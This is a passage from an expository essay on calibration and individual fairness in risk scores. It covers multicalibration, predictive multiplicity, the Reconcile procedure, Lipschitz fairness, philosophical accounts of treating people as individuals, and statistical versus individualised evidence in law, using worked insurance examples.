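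Hu argues that 70% is not necessarily the answer, even though the last row uses everything in the table. A shortage of facts can force a judge to settle on a class without making it a good one. Real people have far more than three characteristics, and a fourth could change the figure again. But her example does not depend on the problem being unsolvable. Even if the last column is the best anyone can do, Emily's 8 corresponds to 70%, while the 8 given to Jamal, a 35-year-old black man, corresponds to 80%. The two scores therefore mean different things even though the scores are calibrated by race and by age.

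The fourth premise is open to an objection. Hu shows that no imperfect predictor is calibrated in every group by defining a group that contains only the people it gets wrong, but nobody could pick out such a group beforehand. Dawid's test avoids this problem by allowing only selections that use the forecaster's information, and it seems fair to hold a predictor to that standard rather than to Hu's. A defender of calibration could then say that scores mean the same thing relative to the information the predictor uses. That is reasonable, but it requires calibration in every group that the information can define, which is much more than calibration by race.

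Hu argues that even if someone discovered a general method for finding each person's right class, the usual case for calibration would still fail. A judge with such a method could look up the frequency in Emily's class directly and would not need a guarantee about what her score means. The guarantee is useful only to someone who knows that the right classes are among the groups checked but has no method for finding them, which is an odd position.

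Hu suspects that writers overlook this problem because of the examples they use. The imaginary people in these examples have only one characteristic, such as their race or which of two rooms they sit in. There is then only one way to classify each person, so the problem cannot arise.

Hu considers two ways of retreating from the claim about individuals. One is to say that the claim was always about groups, meaning that a woman and a man drawn at random from those who score 8 have, on average, the same chance of the outcome. Hu answers that a predictor scores particular people, some of whom are women, and does not issue "woman scores". A fact about the average woman is little comfort to Emily and gives the judge no guidance about the particular defendant. Hu also worries, on ethical grounds, that attention to the average member of a group tends to overlook its most marginalised members.

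Hu finds the other fallback position in Hedden: calibration protects people from unfairness *in virtue of* belonging to a group. On this view, if a score of 8 means a higher risk among men than among women, a judge who treats all 8s alike is unfair to women because they are women. Hu objects that this assumes sex is the right reference class. A judge who looks only at the score treats Emily no more as a woman than as a twenty-year-old. There can be good reasons to say that group membership explains a bad score, for instance when a minority has few records and its outcomes follow a different pattern from everyone else's. But those reasons come from knowing how people built the predictor and for whom, not from the statistics alone.

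Her answer to the second retreat seems stronger than her answer to the first. Emily may get little from an average over women, but a regulator who has to decide whether a tool underestimates or overestimates women's risk needs that average. Hu does not rule out such uses, since she allows that calibration may help diagnose other kinds of unfairness and that someone may yet find a different connection between calibration and fairness. No one seems to have published a reply to her argument so far.

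### Probabilities as the output of a method

Benedikt Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method. A person using such a method first reduces a situation to a simplified description, then applies a rule that turns the description into a number. Jolie's doctors described her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up a frequency. Even the chance of a number at roulette depends on describing the wheel as fair and ignoring how it is spinning. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took the spin into account, and used it in casinos to predict better than the standard odds.

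If this is right, there is no true probability behind the estimates, whether or not the world is deterministic. Höltgen therefore denies that the reference class problem "is actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. He also does not think Hájek's conditional probabilities fully explain the problem, because choosing a reference class does not determine the number. Two mortality tables can give different figures for consumptive Englishmen aged fifty.

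Höltgen argues that people have reason to act on probabilities they have constructed because calibrated forecasts predict totals. If forecasts are calibrated overall on the set of cases that matters, they add up to the number of events in that set. An insurer whose claims all cost the same can then predict its total bill without knowing who will claim. When the stakes differ from case to case, the forecasts have to be calibrated separately on each set of cases with equal stakes. Höltgen proves that, under this condition, the total of the expected gains and losses equals the total that people actually receive. For example, if you lose one unit of happiness by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and three by getting wet, it is worth carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at every value, you will lose no more happiness over the whole period with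 that threshold than with any other.

He shows that a large sample is rarely misleading about the population it comes from. If a method overestimates by 20 percentage points on average across a population, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases will show an overestimate of under five points. He does not claim to prove that a method with a good record will stay calibrated, which would also require assuming, as any prediction does, that next year's cases will resemble this year's.

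Dawid asked whether Jolie was right to treat 87% as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, provided she understood that the risk depended on a model and was not something her doctors had discovered in her. In his view, probabilities are not properties of people. A jobseeker's chance of finding work, for example, depends on how somebody chose to describe her, on the model, and on data about other people. Some actuaries similarly deny that a policyholder has a true expected loss.

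This account of what the insurer is doing is convincing, but it applies less well to the driver, who receives only one of the thousand forecasts the insurer makes each year. Höltgen, who recommends judging policies rather than single decisions, admits that we can't expect calibration over a set as small as a few grave choices, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. He argues that a method's good record still gives a patient some reason to rely on it, but that she may reasonably be more cautious than someone who faces the same choice many times.

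The reference class problem probably also remains. Höltgen tells people to choose a method that is calibrated on the sets they care about, but the insurer and the driver may care about different sets. The insurer needs calibration only over the whole portfolio to predict its total bill, and the flat score provides that. The sixty-four-year-old wants the score to be calibrated for older city drivers as well. There may be no fact about probability that makes her choice of set correct and the insurer's wrong. But she can object, without having a true risk of her own, that the insurer ignored a relevant difference between her and the people whose records it used.

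## Calibration on many overlapping groups

The sixty-four-year-old city driver belongs to two groups with different claim rates, and the insurer has no rule for choosing between them. It can avoid part of the choice by making its scores fit both groups at once, along with every other group it has enough records to check. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this *multicalibration*. Take a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap. A score is multicalibrated on the collection, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

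$$\big|P(Y=1 \mid S=r,\ \text{member of } G) - r\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } r.$$

The definition exempts a small share of each group, so that a score only a handful of people receive cannot spoil the result.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require a predictor to be calibrated on every group that somebody could have picked out beforehand by a simple computation, such as a combination of four recorded facts. They don't require it for groups chosen with hindsight. If an auditor finds at the end of the year that a set of drivers claimed far less often than their scores implied, the insurer may have overlooked something about them, or they may have been lucky. The requirement resembles Dawid's strictest test, restricted to a finite set of records.

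A group does not have to be in the collection to be protected. In the portfolio where the insurer gave everyone in B a score of 10%, including country drivers in the collection would be enough to protect B. The country drivers who score 10% are exactly the 250 in B, and only 5% of them claim, so the insurer would have to correct their score.

### How the algorithm works

1. Give everyone a starting score, either from an existing predictor or simply 50%.
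2. Pick a group in the collection and a score value, and find the members of the group who have that score.
3. If there are enough of them, compare their score with the share who have the outcome. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift these people's score by the difference.
4. Repeat until every group passes at every score value.

The algorithm always stops, even though a repair in one group can spoil the calibration of another that overlaps it. The proof uses the Brier score. Suppose step 3 finds a share $\mu$ of the population whose common score is off by $\Delta$. Their average squared error is, as before, the variance of their outcomes plus $\Delta^2$. The shift removes the $\Delta^2$, so the Brier score for the whole population falls by $\mu\Delta^2$. Because the algorithm ignores tiny sets and tiny gaps, every repair lowers the Brier score by at least some fixed amount,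 and the Brier score cannot go below zero. If each repair covers at least 1% of the population and a gap of at least five points, it lowers the Brier score by at least 0.000025. Starting from the flat score's 0.09, there can be at most 3,600 repairs.

Multicalibration also does not have to reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that running the procedure on any predictor's output produces a multicalibrated predictor that is about as accurate as the original or more so.

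### Repairing the eight-row table

In Hu's example, everyone in eight equal groups has a score of 8, which can be read as 80%. Suppose the algorithm checks calibration among black people, white people, men, women, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so the algorithm starts by correcting them by sex.

| Group | Start | After sex | After race | After age |
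|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, 35 | 80% | 92.5% | 90% | 80% |
| Black woman, 35 | 80% | 67.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Black man, 20 | 80% | 92.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Black woman, 20 | 80% | 67.5% | 70% | 60% |
| White man, 35 | 80% | 92.5% | 95% | 100% |
| White woman, 35 | 80% | 67.5% | 65% | 60% |
| White man, 20 | 80% | 92.5% | 95% | 90% |
| White woman, 20 | 80% | 67.5% | 65% | 70% |
| *Brier score* | 0.1600 | 0.1444 | 0.1438 | 0.1375 |

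Correcting the scores by sex gives men a score of 92.5% and women 67.5%, which breaks calibration by race. Everyone who now scores 67.5% is a woman, but 70% of the black women have the outcome, compared with 65% of the white women. After the algorithm corrects this, the scores are miscalibrated by age at all four score values. After the final corrections, the score in every row matches the share of people in that row who have the outcome, although the collection of groups never included a combination such as 20-year-old white women.

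The Brier score improves at each stage, but some individual scores get worse along the way. Emily, the white woman of twenty, goes from 80% to 67.5%, then to 65%, and finally to the 70% in her row, so the correction by race moves her score further from the right value. The black woman of thirty-five had the right score at the start, and the first correction lowers it by 12.5 points.

This would matter if the algorithm stopped early, as it would with a tolerance of three points. After the correction by sex, every remaining gap by race or by age is 2.5 points, so all six groups pass. The algorithm would leave the black woman of thirty-five with a prediction of 67.5%, although 80% of the people in her row have the outcome. Adding combinations of race and age to the collection would expose the error, because the black 35-year-olds who score 67.5% are exactly the people in her row.

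### Why the groups cannot be too small

The obvious remedy is to add more groups, but there is a limit to how many can be added. A single person is also a group, and a score calibrated on her alone must equal her outcome, or her own probability if she has one. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated on every possible group, and nobody can learn one from a limited number of records. Hu argues that adding groups within that limit may still not determine what a score means.

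Calibrating on many more groups requires little extra data, since the number of records in the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Smaller groups and tighter tolerances require much more data. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound by nearly three, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about forty-five.

Later algorithms need fewer records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error by adding up each group's bias over all the score values and taking the largest total. It proves that the data needed grows as the inverse cube of the permitted error, and that no method can do substantially better. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many records, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. If the number of groups is fixed, four times as many is enough,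 because the insurer can sort people by their combination of groups and use the average for each combination. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of drivers the invented insurer has.

A low error on this measure also doesn't rule out a large bias in a small group, because the measure weights each group's bias by the group's share of the population. If ten of the thousand drivers had scores fifty percentage points too high, they would add only 0.005 to the error.

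An insurer might want the variance and skewness to be right as well as the mean. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that calibrating all three together raises the exponent from three to five, so halving the error takes about 32 times the data rather than 8. Auditing a predictor also takes data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number of records needed to measure multicalibration error has a lower limit that rises with the richness of the collection of groups. This limit holds even with unlimited computing power and even if the predictor gives everyone the same score.

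Computing power is a separate constraint. If a report records a hundred yes-or-no facts about each person, combinations of four facts define about 63 million groups, and the basic algorithm checks them one by one. Faster methods can find a failing group when the groups are of certain kinds. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding one is, in general, as hard as a standard problem in learning theory that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

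They also concede that multicalibration offers little protection where the records are sparse or biased.

### Equally good models that disagree

Even with good records, many different scores can pass the same checks. Computer scientists use the term *predictive multiplicity* when models are about equally accurate but give different predictions for the same person. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) give a medical example in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*. Doctors recommend aspirin for patients at high risk of heart disease but not for those at low risk, and they can estimate that risk with any of three validated scores. When researchers applied all three to a nationally representative population, the recommendation depended on the choice of score for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin. The scores agreed more often about men than about women.

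These three scores came from different data sets, but *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models can differ even when they learn from the same records, because training often involves random choices. Someone refused a loan might have got it if the computer had started from a different random number. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near the decision threshold, where a small difference changes the result, and that members of minority groups are disproportionately affected.

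The problem is less common when the models' predictions overlap more. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of tools that predict reoffending, concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest, because many different models can still make the same prediction for most people.

For example, the thousand drivers can be divided by both parking place and experience, with 250 in each combination. One model uses only parking place, and the other uses only experience.

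| Drivers | True rate | Parking model | Experience model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, experienced | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Country, novice | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| City, experienced | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| City, novice | 22% | 15% | 15% |

Both models are calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.0875. One gives a novice in the country a probability of 5%, and the other gives her 15%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls the spread of probabilities that good models give one person the *prediction range*, and hers is ten percentage points. Accuracy alone gives the insurer no reason to prefer either figure.

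### The Reconcile procedure

Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that the insurer doesn't have to choose, because the disagreement shows where to look for errors. Their procedure, Reconcile, works on two models at a time. The user decides how large a gap $\varepsilon$ between two predictions counts as a disagreement, and what share $\mu_0$ of the population is too large for the models to disagree about.

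1. Find everyone on whom the two models differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If they make up less than $\mu_0$ of the population, stop.
2. Divide them into those to whom the first model gives the higher figure and those to whom the second does.
3. In each part, compare both models' average prediction with the share who had the outcome.
4. Take the worst error, weighing the squared gap by the number of people, and shift that model's predictions in that part by the gap (rounded slightly). Then return to step 1.

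Let $\varepsilon$ be five points and $\mu_0$ be 10%. The models disagree about the 250 experienced city drivers, for whom the parking model predicts the higher rate, and about the 250 country novices, for whom the experience model does. The actual claim rate in both sets is 8%. In each set, the higher prediction is 15%, which is seven points too high, and the lower one is three points too low. Two repairs reduce the 15% predictions to 8%. The models' predictions then never differ by more than three points, and each model has a Brier score of about 0.0863.

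This always works, for a simple reason. If the models disagree about at least $\mu_0$ of the population, one of the two parts contains at least half of those people. In that part the models' averages are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so whatever the true average is, at least one model misses it by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least $\mu_0\varepsilon^2/8$, and rounding can waste at most half of the gain. If the models start with Brier scores $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of repairs $T$ therefore satisfies

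$$T \le \frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{\mu_0\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the drivers this allows 11,200 repairs, and two were enough. The procedure needs fresh records that neither model learned from, but the number does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use. The result is that nobody can be stuck with two equally accurate models that disagree widely and cannot be improved. (An insurer with only two facts could simply tabulate the four combinations. Reconcile is useful when the models draw on hundreds.)

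Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the first empirical test of Reconcile in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. In 4,517 runs on five data sets, including the COMPAS records, Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, while the theorem allowed an average of 2,817. In nearly every run, the models ended with no disagreements. But they counted only gaps of more than twenty percentage points as disagreements, so two models could still have put the same defendant's risk at 30% and 48%.

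With more than two models, the result also depends on the order in which one reconciles them. On one data set about incomes, different orders gave final squared errors of 0.146 and 0.155. Reconcile makes the choice of model less arbitrary, but some arbitrariness remains because one still has to choose an order.

### Agreement and truth

In the example, neither repair changed the predictions for city novices, because both models predicted 15% from the start. The true rate for these drivers is 22%. Both models also predicted 5% for experienced country drivers, who claim at a rate of 2% and would pay two and a half times their expected cost. Reconcile finds errors only where someone has proposed a model with a different prediction.

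Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They imagine a place where each day has a 50% chance of rain, and another where God chose half the days at random in advance and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No weather record could distinguish the two, so no procedure that works from records could discover the true probabilities. Two people who both forecast 50% have nothing to reconcile unless a better forecaster comes along, in which case everyone would have to admit that 50% was not the best available forecast.

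Models that nearly agree on scores may also lead to different decisions. Suppose the course that prevents a claim costs 600 euros, so the threshold for sending a driver is 6%. After reconciliation, the parking model gives country novices 5% and experienced city drivers 8%, and the experience model gives them 8% and 5%. The insurer would send the 250 experienced city drivers if it used the parking model, and the 250 country novices if it used the experience model. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) addresses this problem with a method that aligns the models on the best action as well as on the probability.

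Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is one of the last 1%, about whom the models still disagree. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. But since there are few people like him, an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them. This is a good answer for Kasey, but it doesn't help the experienced country driver, whose case looks settled because both models make the same mistake.

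### Scores with a random element

In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020), Zhao, Ma and Ermon try to protect each person directly, without naming any groups. They consider outcomes measured on a scale, such as the cost of a driver's claims, rather than yes-or-no outcomes. The forecast assigns probabilities to a range of possible costs. It is *individually calibrated* if, for each person separately, the cost falls below the forecast's median half the time, below its 90th percentile nine times in ten, and so on.

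A fixed forecast can do this only if it gives the person's exact chances, and nobody could confirm that it does. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any test a fixed forecaster might pass on the available data, there is another possible world where its forecasts are badly wrong and it is at least as likely to pass.

They avoid this by adding randomness to the forecast. For each person, the computer draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, and its training rewards it for placing the actual outcome at that percentile of the forecast. If $r$ is 0.9, the forecast should be low, so that the actual cost falls near its top end, and if $r$ is 0.1, it should be high. Take a driver who is certain to cost 1,000 euros. A fixed forecast with a median of 900 is always too low for her, while a successful randomised forecast has a median below 1,000 on half the draws and above it on the rest.

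If forecasts are individually calibrated for nearly everyone, they are also nearly calibrated in every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody thought to list. When Zhao and colleagues predicted crime rates in American communities, forecasters trained for individual calibration were better calibrated on the groups that fared worst. Their forecasts were also vaguer, which is a serious drawback. A forecaster can trivially achieve individual calibration with useless forecasts. The method works best when outcomes are almost certain given the facts, which a driver's claims are not.

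In a simulation, a bank earned less with the randomised forecasts than with ordinary ones when customers applied at random. It earned more with the randomised forecasts when customers applied only if they expected the bank to overrate them, because customers no longer had a predictable error to exploit.

A randomised score is fairer in one respect, because no driver is certain in advance to get a score that is too high, as the country drivers are under the flat score. But the calibration guarantee holds over all the draws the computer might have made, and each driver gets only one. If the insurer draws many times for a driver and averages the results, the individual calibration disappears. Two drivers with identical records can also get different forecasts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a predictor that gives half of a group of identical people a score of 1 and the other half 0,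 though each has a 50% chance of the outcome, and call it "arguably discriminatory". Drawing the scores by lot removes any suspicion of favouritism, but it still treats identical people differently.

The answer probably depends on how often the draw is repeated. Behzad and colleagues cite an argument that randomised predictions may suit repeated, low-stakes decisions, where one person's good and bad draws have time to even out. A prisoner applying for parole may get only one draw, and if it goes against him, he could reasonably ask why the court added chance to an already uncertain forecast.

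## What fairness to an individual requires

Suppose a computer draws risk scores partly at random, and two prisoners with identical records get different ones. The prisoner with the higher score could object that the court treated him differently from the other man. He could also object that nobody should lose a year of freedom because of a random number, whatever happens to anyone else. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished these complaints in 1974, according to whether what a person is due depends on how other people fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them *comparative* and *non-comparative*, and notes that some scholars would call only the comparative complaint a matter of fairness and the other a matter of justice.

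One way to distinguish a comparative complaint from a complaint about what a person is owed is to imagine treating everyone equally badly. The insurer that scored everyone in group B at 10% refused country drivers in B but accepted country drivers in A, who carry the same risk. If it refused the country drivers in A too, the comparative complaint would disappear. But if a careful driver is owed the chance to buy insurance, the country drivers in B would still have a complaint, and those in A would now have the same one.

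### Like treatment for like people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the comparative idea into a mathematical condition. Suppose somebody has assigned a distance $d(x,y)$ to every pair of people. It is zero if the two are alike in every way that matters for the decision, and it grows as they differ more. A score $s$ treats like people alike if

$$|s(x) - s(y)| \le L \cdot d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y,$$

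where $L$ is a constant. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues state it for decisions and build the constant into the distance. Their decision rule gives each person a probability of each outcome, and two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between the people. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference is simply the gap between their chances of a yes.

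The scores for A and B violate this condition. If only parking places matter, a country driver in A and a country driver in B are at distance zero, yet they score 5% and 10%. No constant fixes this, because any constant times zero is zero. The flat score satisfies the condition, as does any rule that gives everybody the same chance.

Dwork and colleagues point this out themselves. They look for the rule that minimizes the decision-maker's loss among those that satisfy the condition. Suppose the insurer with the original thousand drivers wants to accept country drivers and refuse city drivers, and a regulator has set the distance between them at 0.3. Their chances of acceptance may then differ by at most 30 percentage points. If the insurer gains more from a country driver than it loses on a city driver, its best rule is to accept all the country drivers and 70% of the city drivers, chosen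 at random. If it loses more on a city driver than it gains from a country driver, it should accept 30% of the country drivers and no city drivers.

Either way, some identical drivers get opposite answers. The condition allows this because the drivers had the same chance before the draw, so it would not support the unlucky prisoner's complaint.

The condition also limits how differently an insurer may treat two people, but does not determine which of them should be treated better. When the insurer mixed up its files, it scored country drivers at 15% and city drivers at 5%. The ten-point gap is the same as in the correct scores, so either both sets of scores meet the condition or neither does.

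Whoever sets the distance therefore makes most of the moral judgements. Dwork and colleagues consider setting it one of the hardest parts of their approach. Ideally the distance would express the truth about who is similar, but they expect it to be society's best current approximation. They don't trust the company making the decisions to supply it. They would have a regulator impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what "similar" means and describes a proposal to bring in a human arbiter. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, lists other attempts, including one that learns the distance from a panel of ethical experts who compare pairs of candidates.

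A panel may judge better than a company, but it still has to decide which differences matter. The condition doesn't settle whether the city driver should pay 1,500 euros or 1,000. It can allow both tariffs if where drivers park is a relevant difference, but if it isn't, all drivers are at distance zero and only the flat tariff passes. The regulator could avoid this choice by defining distance as the difference between two people's true risks, but only if people have true risks, which Dawid doubts. If they don't, the regulator has to decide which facts the risks should take into account, which is the reference class problem again.

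Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, use merit instead of an externally chosen distance. They define an applicant's quality $q$ as the gain the decision-maker can expect from choosing that applicant. If $\pi$ is the chance of being chosen, the rule for any two applicants $i$ and $j$ is

$$\pi_i > \pi_j \quad \text{only if} \quad q_i > q_j.$$

Fairness in this sense requires that a lender never favour a worse applicant over a better one, or either of two equally good applicants over the other. If a better applicant is one with a lower risk of a claim, this rules out acting on the mixed-up files. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance would still meet this requirement.

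A lender who already knew every applicant's quality would lose nothing by following this rule, since it would want the best applicants anyway. But lenders have to learn who the best applicants are. Joseph and colleagues consider a lender that sees one applicant from each of $k$ groups in every round, picks one, and finds out only how that loan turns out. To be fair in every round, it must give two applicants equal chances of being picked until the evidence clearly separates them. If it can't separate Ann from Bob, or Bob from Carol, it must give all three equal chances, even when Carol is clearly better than Ann.

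This slows learning considerably. In the simplest case, where applicants from the same group are interchangeable, the number of rounds before the lender does reasonably well grows as $k^3$, compared with $k$ for a lender free of the rule, so doubling the number of groups $k$ makes the fair lender's wait about eight times as long. For some problems the wait grows exponentially with the number of facts about each applicant. This can happen when borrowers are likely to repay only if they meet every requirement on a list, such as having a degree and a clean driving record, and the lender has to discover what is on the list.

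Better applicants lose chances during the wait, but under the rule this isn't unfair to them. The rule also equates merit with benefit to the lender. A borrower who repays early may earn a bank less interest than one who repays late, but few people would call her less deserving. The expected gain also depends on what the lender knows. If nobody records where B's drivers park, the rule treats them all as equally good.

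### Treating someone as an individual

*Differences That Make a Difference* describes a well-qualified young woman whose prospective employer worries that women leave their jobs to raise children. She has never considered doing so, and she tells him, "Don't judge me by my group!" He will have to compare her with other people somehow, so it is unclear what she is asking him to do instead.

Benjamin Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), distinguishes two senses of treating people as individuals. The sense he calls thin means deciding case by case, with detailed information and narrow reference classes. A town treats dogs as individuals in this sense if it tests each one for safety instead of banning certain breeds. Case-by-case decisions are often more accurate but require more resources, and an official can forgo them without wronging anyone. In 1979 the US Supreme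 Court upheld a New York transit authority's refusal to employ anyone receiving methadone treatment. The court thought the blanket rule "probably unwise" but found no disrespect in it.

The thick sense concerns respect. Eidelson holds that individuality matters morally because people shape their own lives. To respect it, a decision-maker has to take account of what a person's *self-defining choices* reveal about her. An employer who ignored the young woman's record of ambitious career choices would fail her in this way. But Eidelson thinks respect never requires anyone to exclude true and relevant information, even about race. Where discrimination is common, a judge of someone's achievements may need to know her race to see how much effort they took. Eidelson's earlier *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) likewise denies that the duty is a ban on generalising. (He allows that an act can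 still be disrespectful because of what it conventionally expresses.)

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that even judgements that seem purely personal rely on generalisations, such as the assumption that people who kept their promises before will probably keep them again. He concludes that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. By this standard, an employer who uses a detailed statistical model can treat an applicant as an individual even when an interviewer who relies on a hunch does not.

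On this view, an insurer that ignores a driver's eyesight test fails her, even though the test has nothing to do with her choices. Eidelson's account gives special weight to the advanced driving course she chose to take, so it better explains why ignoring the course would feel insulting. But it has trouble explaining cases involving small children. A doctor who treats a baby according to the average for its age, without reading its chart, seems to neglect the baby as an individual even though it has made no self-defining choices.

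More individual treatment isn't always better or fairer. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that it can leave the person worse off, and that equality sometimes requires ignoring differences. Frederick Schauer's work supports the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with airport security, where every passenger's bag goes through the scanner although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon.

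Renée Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), also rejects the idea that judges merely need more detail. A risk tool with hundreds of variables is more personal than a fixed sentence, but it still predicts what a man will do from what other people did. She argues that people are owed a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, so that a procedure can be justified to each person it affects and not only by its average results. Crimes by other members of a man's group don't weaken his claim to be free of extra suspicion or punishment. She sets three conditions for using a factor to predict crime.

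- People must be able to control it deliberately.
- They must know that officials use it, clearly enough to avoid it or object to it.
- Any extra burden it unavoidably creates must be outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear it.

The first condition excludes sex and race. It also excludes a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighbourhood, because people have little real chance of escaping them. Many existing tools would fail this condition. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, lists financial stress, parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence among the factors that can raise an offender's score. Jorgensen would allow some predictors, such as buying large quantities of the fertiliser ammonium nitrate, which can be a step towards making a bomb.

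Jorgensen argues that offenders gaming the predictors they know about, which officials might raise as a concern, matters only if people can easily change a predictor without changing what it stands for. Law schools publish their use of an entrance test, and applicants who practise for it get better at the reasoning the schools want. Likewise, someone who avoids buying the fertiliser makes it harder for themselves to carry out an attack.

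Jorgensen and Eidelson disagree about the remedy. Eidelson would add information about a person's choices and keep everything else that is relevant, while Jorgensen would remove accurate information about things the person could do nothing about. A court that follows her rule would ignore some useful predictors, and may therefore release people who go on to hurt someone. She answers that lower crime for the public cannot compensate a particular person for losing basic protections. That is persuasive about detaining someone because of his neighbourhood, but the future victims are particular people too. Her argument also depends heavily on the criminal context, since an insurer that sets a premium is not accusing anyone of a crime or threatening them with jail.

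Her complaint is mainly non-comparative. She holds that everyone is owed a sufficient chance of avoiding hostile encounters with the police, though she adds that nobody's chance should be much worse than other people's. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera builds on this work to argue that making risk tools fairer or more accurate cannot make it right to punish people for what they are predicted to do.

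### Evidence about this very person

Courts faced the problem of judging one person by a group long before they had risk scores. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets, and the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. By that standard the organisers should win, and they should also win against each of the other spectators, including the 499 who paid.

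The 50.1% figure is a calibrated flat score. Ruling against everyone would produce 499 errors, the fewest this evidence allows, while ruling for everyone would produce 501. Still, most people think the court should dismiss the case.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson explained this by whether the evidence has an appropriate causal connection with the fact in dispute. She calls evidence that does "individualised". If a witness says she saw the defendant climb the fence, and he did climb it, then his climbing caused her to say so. Evidence of a cause of the act, such as a motive, can also be individualised. The attendance figures have no such connection with this man, so if a court relied on them and was right about him, it would be right by luck.

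American judges have made a similar distinction. Jorgensen recounts the case of Charles Shonubi, whom a court convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. His sentence depended on the total amount, but officers had found drugs on only one trip, so the trial court multiplied the amount from that trip by eight. After an appeal, prosecutors offered statistics on couriers who had used the same smuggling method and been arrested at the same airport. The appeal court sent the case back again because the figures related to drug trafficking generally "and not to Shonubi specifically".

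Critics of the distinction between statistical and individualised evidence, including Schauer, reply that all evidence is statistical. A court believes an eyewitness because people with normal eyesight usually recognise what they see at a similar distance and in similar light. This is a frequency among other witnesses on other occasions, and somebody has to choose the reference class. Fingerprints and confessions also depend on how often such evidence is right. These critics question why a court should accept the word of a witness who is right four times in five but refuse an equally reliable statistic.

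Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 spectators paid, so the attendance figures make it 80% likely that the defendant is a gatecrasher. If the witness's testimony also makes it 80% likely, both kinds of evidence lead to mistaken verdicts equally often, and a court that cares only about its error rate has no reason to prefer the witness.

This reply shows that individualised evidence also depends on generalisation, but not that the two kinds of evidence work in the same way. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that they differ in *sensitivity*. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have said that she saw him climb the fence, but the attendance figures would only have changed to 201 paying spectators out of 1,000, and he would still have lost. (With Cohen's original numbers, one more payment would have lowered the probability to exactly 50%, but that is an accident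 of the example.) A spectator who expects to lose whatever he does has no reason to buy a ticket. Sensitive evidence lets people affect the verdict by their own conduct, which is close to the aim of Jorgensen's condition about control.

She also suggests that anyone who harms a person because of a probability needs a *resilient* one, meaning that further information would be unlikely to bring it below the required level. A ticket stub would immediately overturn the inference from the attendance figures. It might overturn the witness's evidence too, so the two cases seem to differ in resilience only by degree.

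A forecast is harder to fit into this picture, because the event hasn't happened yet and can't have caused any evidence. Thomson's account could still admit causes of the event. Poor eyesight would count as evidence about a particular driver, and a name would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers called Jamila who defaulted, so that its model marks down the next Jamila. Her name has no plausible connection with whether she will repay. (If the name stands in for race, the case is different.)

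The split score falls between these. City traffic may well cause accidents, but a city driver who takes great care gets the same 15% as one who doesn't. Readings from a device that recorded her speed would depend on how she drives. Even so, the insurer doesn't need to meet the standard of a court, because charging a driver 1,500 euros doesn't mean claiming that she will crash, whereas a court that rules against the man at the rodeo is claiming that he failed to pay.

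### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

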